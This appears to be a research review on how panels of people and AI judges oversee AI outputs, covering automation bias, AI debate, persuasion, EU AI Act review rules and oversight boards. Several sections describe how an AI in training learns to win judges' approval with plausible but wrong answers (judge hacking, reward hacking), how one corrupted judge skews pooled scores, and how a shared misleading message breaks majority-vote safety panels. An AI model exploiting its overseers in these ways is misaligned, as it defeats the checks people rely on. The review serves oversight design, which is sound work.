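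Teams in this experiment were less prone to automation bias than individuals, whereas Chiang and colleagues found the reverse. The tasks may explain the difference, because a student who has solved a logic puzzle can demonstrate the answer to the others, but nobody can demonstrate that a defendant will reoffend. Another possible explanation is that the Milan students committed to private answers before they saw any advice, while Chiang's participants saw the AI's prediction from the start. Either explanation would be encouraging for a panel checking code or drug doses, whose members can often demonstrate an error, but would offer little help to a panel rating how offensive a joke is.

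### Several AI advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant decided alone, so the experiment doesn't show how human groups decide. The main study had 260 participants, all recruited through a Japanese website. Each judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each case, they gave their own answer, read each AI's prediction and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right 70% of the time.

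Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and the typical participant's accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five AIs were no better than three on any task.

How far the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows how often people with five AI advisers changed their initial answer to match the AI majority:

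| Task | All five AIs agreed | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI clearly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, though the smaller drop on the income task could have been due to chance. This resembles Asch's finding that people conform less to a majority when one other person dissents. But switching to a unanimous panel's answer can be sensible, because independent advisers are more likely to be right when they all agree than when they split. A test for over-reliance needs to look at people who started with the right answer when the AI majority was wrong.

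When three AIs all gave the same wrong answer, people who had started with the correct answer were much more likely to give it up. On the income task, only 21% kept it when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when one of the three was right. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating. But with five AIs, a single dissenting AI did not significantly help people keep a correct answer on any task.

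Dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice. When participants on the reoffending task disagreed with the majority of five AIs, 67% of their final answers were right if the AIs were unanimous and 37% if one AI dissented. A dissenting AI seems to make people more cautious about the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose when the AIs would disagree, so disagreement was probably more common on difficult cases, and that difficulty may account for some of the apparent effect of dissent.

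The AIs were also less independent than they looked. All the advisers for a given task were simple prediction models trained on the same 500 cases, and GPT-4o wrote all their explanations. A reviewer who reads five explanations may think that five experts have confirmed an answer, when most of the agreement comes from shared training data. A company that uses several AI judges should tell reviewers which ones share a developer or an underlying model. It could also show them how often all the judges have been wrong on the same case.

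Another 88 participants received advice from three AIs made to seem more human, with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. These participants were no more accurate than people who saw the plain version, and they relied on the advice about as much.

### An AI that argues the other side

In a later experiment, Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI recommendation and had a separate language model act as devil's advocate (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, 2024). Some versions of the devil's advocate challenged the recommendation, and others challenged the majority's view. The researchers found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately.

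In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues studied twelve groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. A language model supplied counterarguments during some of the discussions, and members were more satisfied with those discussions and their outcomes. Satisfaction matters if it encourages a junior reviewer to speak, but a group can be satisfied with a wrong decision.

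Like a person assigned to disagree, an AI critic may object without knowing what is wrong. It can also do harm by objecting to everything. Suppose an AI's recommendations are right 90% of the time, and a critic makes a panel 10 percentage points less likely to follow each one, right or wrong. The panel's accuracy would fall by 8 points. To improve accuracy, the critic has to reduce trust in wrong recommendations much more than in right ones, so experimenters should report the two effects separately.

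### Whether a second person is an independent check

These experiments give a safety team little reason to count a second reviewer as an independent check when both reviewers have seen the same AI recommendation. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, individuals rejected 47% of the AI's wrong predictions. If two such people judged independently, at least one would reject a wrong prediction 72% of the time, but the groups rejected only 32% of wrong predictions.

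That gap may exist because the AI had already influenced everyone in the group, so nobody noticed the error. If so, reviewers should record an opinion before they see the recommendation. Or one member may have noticed the error and then given way, in which case the panel needs a better way to handle disagreement. Chiang and colleagues did not collect private answers before the discussions, so their results can't show which happened more often.

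If either reviewer could reject the AI's recommendation, one objection would be enough, but the pair would also reject many correct recommendations. Individuals in the experiment rejected 37% of the AI's correct predictions, so at least one of two independent reviewers would reject a correct prediction 60% of the time. The rule makes more sense when reviewers rarely object without good reason, or when a third person can check an objection with little effort.

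A second reviewer is more likely to add an independent check if they have relevant knowledge that did not come from the AI. A pharmacist who already knows the correct dose can check a chatbot's answer against it. If an engineer and an administrator have only the answer to go on, their two approvals provide little more assurance than one. None of these experiments included a group member with expertise like the pharmacist's, so they are a poor guide to how often a pharmacist would resist a wrong recommendation.

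Reviewers have to see an AI's answer to judge it, but a company can often hide other AI advice, such as an automated safety label or another model's explanation of why the answer is fine. It can also ask a pharmacist to write down the usual dose before she reads the chatbot's answer. To find out whether a second reviewer is worth the cost, the company could attach wrong safety labels to some outputs with known faults, then compare how many of those faults single reviewers and pairs catch.

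## Experiments in which panels judge arguments made by AI

An AI that recommends an answer can also argue for it, and reviewers then have to decide whether the argument is sound. In AI debate, the judge also hears a second AI argue for the opposite answer, while in consultancy a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

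In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one AI told a panel reviewing drug doses that patients should take a weekly medicine every day. Its opponent would have a reason to point out the error. An engineer on the panel would then know that the dose was in dispute, which he could not learn from the first AI's answer alone.

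In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), only the debaters could read a science-fiction story, so the judges had to rely on what the debaters told them. Human judges did better than AI judges in every arrangement the researchers tried.

### One judge with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who have already taken a side. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Judges gave an answer before and after questioning the AI over three rounds.

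Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% under debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% under consultancy. In the paper's summary, debate's improvement is given as 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare final accuracy under debate with final accuracy under consultancy. Both groups gained about seven points from debate when measured from their own first answers. The summary figures differ so much because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate (63.4% to 56.0%) and sceptics more accurate (59.3% to 64.3%).

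Consultancy also looks bad partly because the consultant is wrong so often. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% of the time when it defended the wrong one. At those rates, judges would be 70% accurate, the same as with debate, if the consultant were right 70% of the time, and 79% accurate if it were right 90% of the time. Debate's advantage is therefore in the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the ones a review panel is there to catch. But the experiment doesn't show that debate would make reviewers more accurate overall in everyday use.

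### Debates before groups of people

Carro and colleagues extended debate to groups. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, on American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it only paid for research into such flights and then gave up on them.

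Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides for three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. The copy defending the false statement about supersonic flights wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

About 690 people took part through the recruitment website Prolific, and the researchers kept 507 responses after removing those that appeared inattentive or rushed. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs so that they could see debate both correct and mislead people. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate or questioned the consultant, and answered again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

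In one experiment, 127 people then joined a text chat in small groups. The paper gives the group size as two to four in one place and three or four in another, which implies between 32 and 63 groups. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator, encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. Members then answered individually for a third time and did not have to agree. In another experiment, 105 people each joined a chat with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. The researchers did not tell participants who or what they were talking to.

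| Arrangement | Answers scored | Correct at first | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One judge, debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
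| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Among the single judges who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. With consultancy, 16 improved and 18 got worse, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The single judges' 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because they began well below chance. People in the two discussion experiments also read a debate alone before talking to anyone, so their answers up to that point can be combined with the single judges' answers. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards. This ten-point gain is smaller, but it comes from more than three times as many people. Together with Rahman and colleagues' result, it is reasonable evidence that debate helps individual human judges on factual questions.

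### Is voting really best?

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains among the group procedures, but they simulated the votes. They sorted people who had read the same debate into artificial groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided. For people who later discussed the debate with others, they used the answers given before the discussion.

Among the 216 people in the 72 artificial groups, individual accuracy rose by about 13 points, because 43 people switched to the right answer and 15 switched to the wrong one. The accuracy of the groups' majority votes rose by 19 points. Condorcet's theorem implies that majorities will improve more than individuals when members go from usually wrong to usually right. If three independent judges each improved from 45% to 58%, their majority would improve from 42.5% to 61.9%, which is very close to what Carro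 and colleagues found. Part of the larger gain therefore comes from majority voting lowering the starting accuracy, from 45% to 42.5% in this example.

The procedures had similar final accuracy, which is a better basis for comparison. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, confidence-weighted votes 65.3%, and people who had discussed the debate 62.2%. With only 72 groups, each voting result has a margin of error of about 11 points.

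The voting score also counts one decision per group, whereas the discussion score counts each member's own answer. If three independent people are each right 62.2% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. People who have just talked to one another are less independent, so a vote after discussion might be right less often than that. Carro and colleagues could check this, because members recorded an answer after the chat.

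Voting did no worse than discussion in this experiment and costs less than a meeting, which gives a company a practical reason to prefer it, but the experiment doesn't establish that voting is more accurate.

### Who changed their mind in the chat

Of the 127 participants who took part in the discussion, 28 changed their answers after the debate, 21 for the better and seven for the worse. Only 13 changed their answers after the chat that followed, six for the better and seven for the worse. An experiment of this size could have missed a true effect of about five points, or slightly more, in either direction. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 during the chat, so judging the discussion by how sure people felt afterwards would have made it seem worthwhile.

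Talking probably did so little partly because members had little to tell one another. Everyone in a group had read the same debate, and nobody could consult a reference book. Somebody who remembered seeing Concorde, the supersonic airliner, could have assured the others that it flew, much as the pharmacist could vouch for the dose. But the researchers did not arrange for any group to include such a person. They also reported changes of mind according to members' general beliefs, so we can't tell whether a lone correct member usually persuaded the others or gave in. The experiment is decent evidence that a short chat adds little when everyone has the same material, but we can't conclude much from it about panels with an informed member.

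The chats with two AIs don't show much benefit either. The two AIs argued for opposite answers, so each chat was in effect a second debate. Participants' accuracy rose by three points during the chats, which could easily be chance.

### What confidence added

Carro and colleagues weighted votes by reported confidence, because a panel seldom knows how accurate its members are. Before the debate, the confidence-weighted vote was right in 33 of the 72 groups and the simple majority in 31. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45. The debate therefore added 14 correct decisions under either rule, and weighting by confidence made very little difference.

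Confidence still helped predict accuracy. In data from the single judges and the discussion experiments, 61% of all judgments after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of judgments reached that level of confidence. A company could accept the verdicts that reviewers are sure of and send the rest to someone with more knowledge.

Sorting by confidence would be risky for outputs that mislead most people, because Koriat found that people are often confident when they share a common mistake. In Carro and colleagues' study, the confidence-weighted vote after the debate was right in 31 of the 36 groups where most members had started with the right general belief, but in only 16 of the 36 where most had started with the wrong one.

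### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to panels of three or seven AI judges. AI models could already answer most of the questions, so the researchers instructed some judges to hold the right general belief and others to hold the wrong one. Uniform panels used copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels used different models, each playing a person with a different background.

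When three copies had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels whose majority held the right belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. But Carro and colleagues counted deadlocked panels as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels deadlocked, and the net loss was 19 correct decisions, so deadlock may explain much of the drop. A safety team would want to know how many errors were deadlocks and how many were wrong agreements, because it can send a deadlocked case to another panel but will probably never recheck a case its panel agreed on.

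Judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than judges in the majority. In uniform panels of three that were free to disagree, 25% of minority judges did so, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panels had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. In uniform panels that were free to disagree, minority judges who were right abandoned the right answer more often than those who were wrong adopted it. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels, but the difference in panels of three could be due to chance, and it was reversed in mixed panels.

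Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. This is a weak test of panel size, because the researchers fixed every majority at two to one or four to three and gave half the panels of each size a majority with the wrong belief. That removes the advantage a larger panel has under Condorcet's theorem.

Discussion helped only the mixed panels. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in uniform ones. The pattern was similar but weaker in panels of three. The mixed judges differed in their underlying model and their invented background, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

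Weighting the AI judges' votes by confidence did not clearly improve on a simple majority vote. The judges were more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were correct, so the weighting could give a wrong answer more weight.

Other work suggests that the quality of the individual judges limits what an AI panel can do. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy only when the AI judge was above a certain level of ability. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, in *RoPoLL*, show mathematically that when AI judges' scores are pooled in the standard way, one corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. On a scale with fixed ends, such as 0 to 10, though, one judge in three can move the average by at most a third of the scale. The median protects such a panel better, because one faulty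 judge can't push it outside the range of the other two ratings.

### One misleading message for every judge

The judges on an AI panel often read the same summary or discussion history before they vote. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested what happens when that shared text is wrong. Six fairly small AI models labelled items safe or unsafe, first alone and then after reading a message in which six invented colleagues all gave the wrong label. In a comparison condition, the colleagues abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four models called it unsafe.

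One item was the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" All six models called it safe when they judged it alone, and all six called it unsafe after reading the message. Results for harmless items in all six data sets followed the same pattern:

| What the models had read | Harmless items flagged by the average model | Harmless items flagged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 36.4% | 21.6% |
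| Six colleagues abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six colleagues give the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

In the first two rows, majority voting corrected some of the models' errors. In the last row, it added errors because most of the models were wrong. If six judges each flagged 87.5% of harmless items independently, at least four would flag a given harmless item 97% of the time. The panel flagged 100% because some of the models flagged practically everything.

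When the message contradicted their earlier answer, the models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time. The panel therefore missed only slightly more harmful items after the misleading message (7.7%, up from 6.3%), but it blocked every harmless output. A team that measured only missed harms could overlook this failure.

Hu and Qu also tried the message on four of OpenAI's commercial models. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed every correct "safe" label, while GPT-4.1 mini changed 8–20% of them, depending on the data set. In a separate test on one of the six original models, an instruction to think independently reversed 44% of the changed verdicts. Giving each judge a separate copy of the material, without the others' opinions, would prevent this problem.

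### Why people may behave differently

These two results may not hold for people. Carro and colleagues' uniform panels consisted of copies of one model, which share more weaknesses than three colleagues do. The researchers also told the judges to answer from an assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so some judges may have changed their answers because those instructions conflict. People in the same study seldom changed their minds during discussion, but nobody required them to agree.

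Hu and Qu's models read scripted lines from invented colleagues, with no live discussion. Several followed those colleagues far more readily than people followed Asch's helpers. People may also be less ready than the models to say "unsafe". Reviewers whose employer is about to launch a product, for example, might find it easier to move towards "safe".

A majority vote of human reviewers will also be wrong if a misleading briefing persuades four out of six of them. In a milder form of this problem, groups of people have accepted an AI's wrong recommendation more often than individuals did. A safety team could adapt Hu and Qu's test by asking reviewers to label outputs with known answers, first alone and then after reading the kind of briefing the panel normally receives.

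### How persuasive an AI can be

An AI may also change reviewers' minds by arguing well for a wrong answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

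Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a conversation about something else did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a charity.

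The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write. Its replies in the first experiment averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A company could therefore limit how much an AI may write in defence of its own output. But the limit would also remove useful evidence, so reviewers should still be able to ask for more detail on a specific point.

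These conversations involved one person at a time and policy questions with no correct answer, so they measured how far opinions moved, not how often people were misled. In a debate, the opposing AI is equally fluent, which should cancel some of the advantage of fluency, but a panel that hears from only one AI doesn't have that protection.

Letting reviewers check an AI's claims may help less than hoped. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to difficult questions on law, surgery and translation, and let them research the answers online. After their research, participants became more confident in the answers even when they were wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence that supported an answer they had already read. A pharmacist checking an AI's advice on a dose could guard against this by looking up the dose first,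 but most reviewers won't know in advance which fact to check.

### Can a jury resist an AI that exploits its errors?

An AI in training can learn from thousands of verdicts which misleading arguments its judges reward. Researchers call this judge hacking. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that when AI judges have no reference answer, they rate how plausible an answer looks, and that a model trained on those ratings learns to get high ratings for answers that are plausible but wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, reports that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, and that training with debate can reduce the problem.

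In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for using juries. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk. For example, if one reviewer trusts any answer with footnotes, another trusts confident language and a third trusts neither, an argument that fools one of them may not persuade the other two.

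The benefit of using a panel instead of a single judge depends on how many different arguments the AI can try. If a misleading argument has a 20% chance of fooling each judge independently, it fools a majority of three judges 10.4% of the time, about half as often as it fools one judge. With ten such arguments, the chance that at least one works is 89% against a single judge and 67% against the panel. With fifty, it is above 99% against either. A panel would slow down an AI that is searching for weaknesses, but might not stop it.

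A jury offers no protection against a weakness that its judges share. Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict that majority voting will preserve a shared error, and it did in Carro and colleagues' uniform AI panels. Human panels can have the same problem, as the engineer and the administrator do with a well-written answer that gives the wrong dose. Discussion might help if one member can explain the trick to the others, but it might do harm if a mistaken member can repeat persuasive points from the AI's argument.

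Carro and colleagues' AI debaters argued for assigned statements and never trained against the panel, so the results describe ordinary debates, not debates with an AI that had learned to exploit its judges. Testing a panel against such an AI would require training one AI against a single judge and another against a panel, then comparing how often each wins with a wrong answer.

Developers can look for the problem without waiting for that experiment. Zhou compared judges' verdicts with correct answers that the judges never saw, and a safety team could do the same with a sample of its training questions. If the panel approves a growing share of the AI's answers while the share that are correct stays the same, the AI is probably learning to persuade the panel.

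## How AI oversight panels are set up and how they differ from other groups

Rules for AI oversight often require human involvement without saying how many people should take part or whether they should talk to one another. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act does specify how many people. It is the only provision in the Act that does, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial commentary.

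### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification. The Act defines such a system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Software that compares faces in a stadium's camera footage with photographs of banned fans would be an example. The wording on AI Act Explorer, a website that reproduces the Act, excludes systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, such as the one that unlocks a phone.

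The European Commission's *Article 14* forbids a stadium to act on a biometric match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Only legislators can therefore exempt a police force, and a false match can do a great deal of damage when it leads to an arrest.

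The Act entered into force in August 2024, but this rule does not apply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026. Amendments in July 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the fields concerned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the need for changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

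The recital that explains the rule, also on AI Act Explorer, allows the two people to work for different organisations and lets the system's operator be one of them. It adds that automatic log entries of their separate checks could be enough. The two could therefore comply without deliberating or even communicating, so research on persuasion is of little use for understanding them. The double reading of mammograms is a closer comparison.

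In effect, the rule allows action on a match only if two people both confirm it. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm one false match in five. Both will confirm a false match 4% of the time if they judge independently, and 12% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because both see the same pair of faces and know that the system has flagged them as a possible match. The rule also blocks more true matches than a single reviewer would. If each reviewer independently rejects one true match in ten, together they will block 19%.

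The paragraph does not specify what happens when one person confirms and the other refuses. If the stadium then asked a third person and acted on any two confirmations, it would in effect be using majority rule, and independent reviewers would let through 10.4% of false matches instead of 4%. A stadium that wants the full protection should treat the first refusal as final unless somebody finds new evidence.

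### How several harm ratings become one label

Annotators on a team also tend to work separately, and a majority vote or a senior reviewer then settles the label. Of the projects described earlier, one used three annotators per item and another used ten. Projects rarely publish how long annotators had for each item.

Some projects could average the ratings instead, which hides disagreement. Suppose three reviewers rate one output's harm at 4, 4 and 4 out of 10, and another's at 10, 1 and 1. Both outputs average 4, so a safety filter trained on the averages receives the same number for each. Yet the first is mildly worrying to everyone, while the second may contain a danger that only one reviewer can recognise.

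Majority labels can lose almost all specialised knowledge. If one reviewer in ten would recognise a certain slur, a random team of ten has a 65% chance of including someone who does. But a majority would recognise it in only about one team in 7,000, so nearly every team will label the slur "safe", however many teams rate it.

A company could keep the individual ratings and send any output with a single very high rating to someone who knows the language or subject. This would catch more slurs but also create more work. If ten reviewers each wrongly flag 2% of harmless outputs, independently of one another, about 18% of harmless outputs will get at least one flag. The company could reduce the extra work by asking for a written reason with every high rating.

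AISI raises the possibility of weighting ratings by confidence, giving less weight either to a rater's unsure choices or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The first method would help the person who recognises the slur, because she is probably sure about this output. The second could count against her if she has a poor record on other subjects.

### A developer's advisers and Meta's Oversight Board

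Some bodies discuss cases and issue decisions or recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from outside the company, settles disputes about what may stay on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Most of its cases concern ordinary posts, but in 2024 it ruled on AI-generated nude images resembling two female public figures.

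The table draws on the December 2023 and April 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and on the Oversight Board's published rules and announcements.

| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Oversight Board case panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Not public | Five |
| Membership | Appointed by OpenAI's leadership | Board members, normally with at least one from the region concerned |
| Decision rule | The chair settles the group's position where necessary | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority |
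| Who can overrule it | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision | A majority of the full Oversight Board must approve an ordinary decision |
| Deadline | No fixed number of days is public | About 90 days, or between 48 hours and 30 days in urgent cases |
| Dissent | Votes and dissents on particular models are not public | The decision can include a minority's view without naming its members |

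The Safety Advisory Group can't block a release by itself. If three members thought a model too dangerous, their influence would depend on whether the chief executive heard their reasons or only the group's recommendation. Outsiders can't tell whether a recommendation was unanimous, so they can't question agreement that seems suspiciously complete. A company could publish how many members dissented and what their concerns were about without revealing names or technical secrets.

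The Oversight Board doesn't disclose which members sat on a panel. This protects them from outside pressure, but readers can't tell whether anyone on the panel had relevant expertise. In urgent cases, the panel's five members decide on a shorter deadline and without the full board's approval, which removes a second check. The board issued its first urgent decisions in December 2023, twelve days after announcing the cases. They concerned two videos from the Israel–Hamas war, one of which Meta's automated tools had removed. The board wanted both videos to stay up behind warning screens.

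Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's decision about an individual post unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's wider policy recommendations. Both arrangements show who has authority over a decision, but not how often the group was right.

### Graders who redid the AI's work

People assigned to oversee an AI may not do the job their employer intends. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people with experience grading psychology or computer science tests. Participants received a sample solution and had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, which is about 15 seconds per answer.

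Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and often frustrating. "You still had to read everything," one complained. Afterwards the groups suggested checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or cases where a student would narrowly fail. Two groups designed screens without an "accept" or "reject" choice for each test, to discourage people from grading everything again.

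But the habit they wanted to discourage has an advantage. A grader who works out a mark first has an opinion that did not come from the AI, like a pharmacist who writes down the usual dose before reading the chatbot's answer. However, careful regrading takes time. If each person can regrade 20 answers in 20 minutes, three people who divide the pile can cover 60 of the 82, with only one reader for each answer. If all three regrade the same 20 so that each answer has a full panel, nobody checks the other 62. A university would probably do best to divide most of the pile and give all three graders a small shared sample to see how often they disagree.

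Participants also had their own ideas about which errors matter. One looked for answers that had received too many points and felt guilty about lowering students' marks. Another looked for students the AI might wrongly fail and found the work more satisfying. A reviewer like the second would correct harsh grades and leave generous ones alone.

The workshops involved only 12 people, did not measure how many AI errors the participants found, and did not require the groups to agree on grades. They are useful evidence about how overseers understand their task, but provide little evidence about how well a panel decides.

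### Human, AI and mixed panels of paper reviewers

A company could also give an AI a seat on a panel. Kim, Yoon and colleagues explored this with scientific papers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers submitted to *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could read the papers' data and code and search the web.

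Individually the AIs did well. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms from the best AI, GPT-5.2, to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. For the 53 papers with three reviews of each kind, Kim and colleagues then combined separate reviews into simulated panels:

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Raised by only one member | Raised by only one member and fully useful |
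|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

"Fully useful" means that a criticism passed all three of the scientists' tests. Three humans raised far more distinct issues than three AIs, but Kim and colleagues limited each AI to five criticisms and set no limit for the humans. Members of the human panel also overlapped less, with 45% of their criticisms raised by only one member, compared with 24% for the AI panel. The limit may explain part of this gap too, since three reviewers who each list only their most important concerns are likely to repeat one another. A fairer test would have asked the humans for their top five.

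The similarity between AI reviewers is still a good reason not to fill a panel with them. About 21% of the possible pairings of comments from two AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two humans. The scientists also noticed mistakes typical of the AIs. One AI criticized an air-quality paper for ignoring a known bias in its data, although the paper described a correction for it. But the AIs also inspected code that human reviewers seldom have time to read.

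A panel of two humans and one AI supplied as many distinct, useful criticisms as three humans, with 17% fewer criticisms to read in total. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that people and AIs raise different kinds of issue, and that AIs did better on technical details such as formal mathematics. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed reviewers and committee members. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that an AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

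None of Kim and colleagues' simulated panels met or reached a verdict, so their results show only what members could bring to a discussion. The human panel's advantage was in issues that only one member noticed, which groups tend to leave out.

### Many cases and one source

Jurors usually spend hours or days on one case, while reviewers of AI outputs may have seconds. Kim and colleagues mention that the AAAI-26 conference used AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. At such volumes, people can't meet to discuss every output. If three people each spend one minute reading each of 1,000 outputs, the reading takes 50 working hours in total. Discussing every output for ten minutes would add 500 hours, while discussing only the 10% on which they disagree would add 50.

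Most companies would discuss only the disagreements. But then the panel would never discuss an output that everybody had approved at first, such as the hospital's appointment system, where each reviewer had a different reason to block it. A company could guard against this by circulating everyone's notes before accepting a unanimous approval, or by having the panel discuss a random sample of unanimous cases.

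Human panels that review AI outputs judge large numbers of mostly harmless cases. This makes them less like juries and more like breast screening readers, who also judge many such cases and mainly discuss the ones they disagree on. How this workload affects the panels is still debated. AISI lists as an open question whether more time per rating would improve alignment overall, since it would also mean less training data.

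The members of a review panel also tend to depend on one source. Jurors all hear the same evidence, but it comes from two opposing sides. A review panel may have little to go on except the AI's own answer, or a log summary written by another AI. This makes it more comparable to groups that share an AI adviser than to groups whose members gather evidence separately. Groups predicting reoffending accepted wrong AI advice more often than individuals did, and people who had all read the same AI debate did not clearly benefit from discussing it. Those participants were not specialists, so a panel that includes one, such as a pharmacist, may do better.

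### A source that may have learned to win approval

Unlike a lawyer trying to persuade a jury, an AI in training may have had the equivalent of practice on thousands of earlier verdicts from the same jurors. AISI also assumes that the AI knows more about the task than its human raters do.

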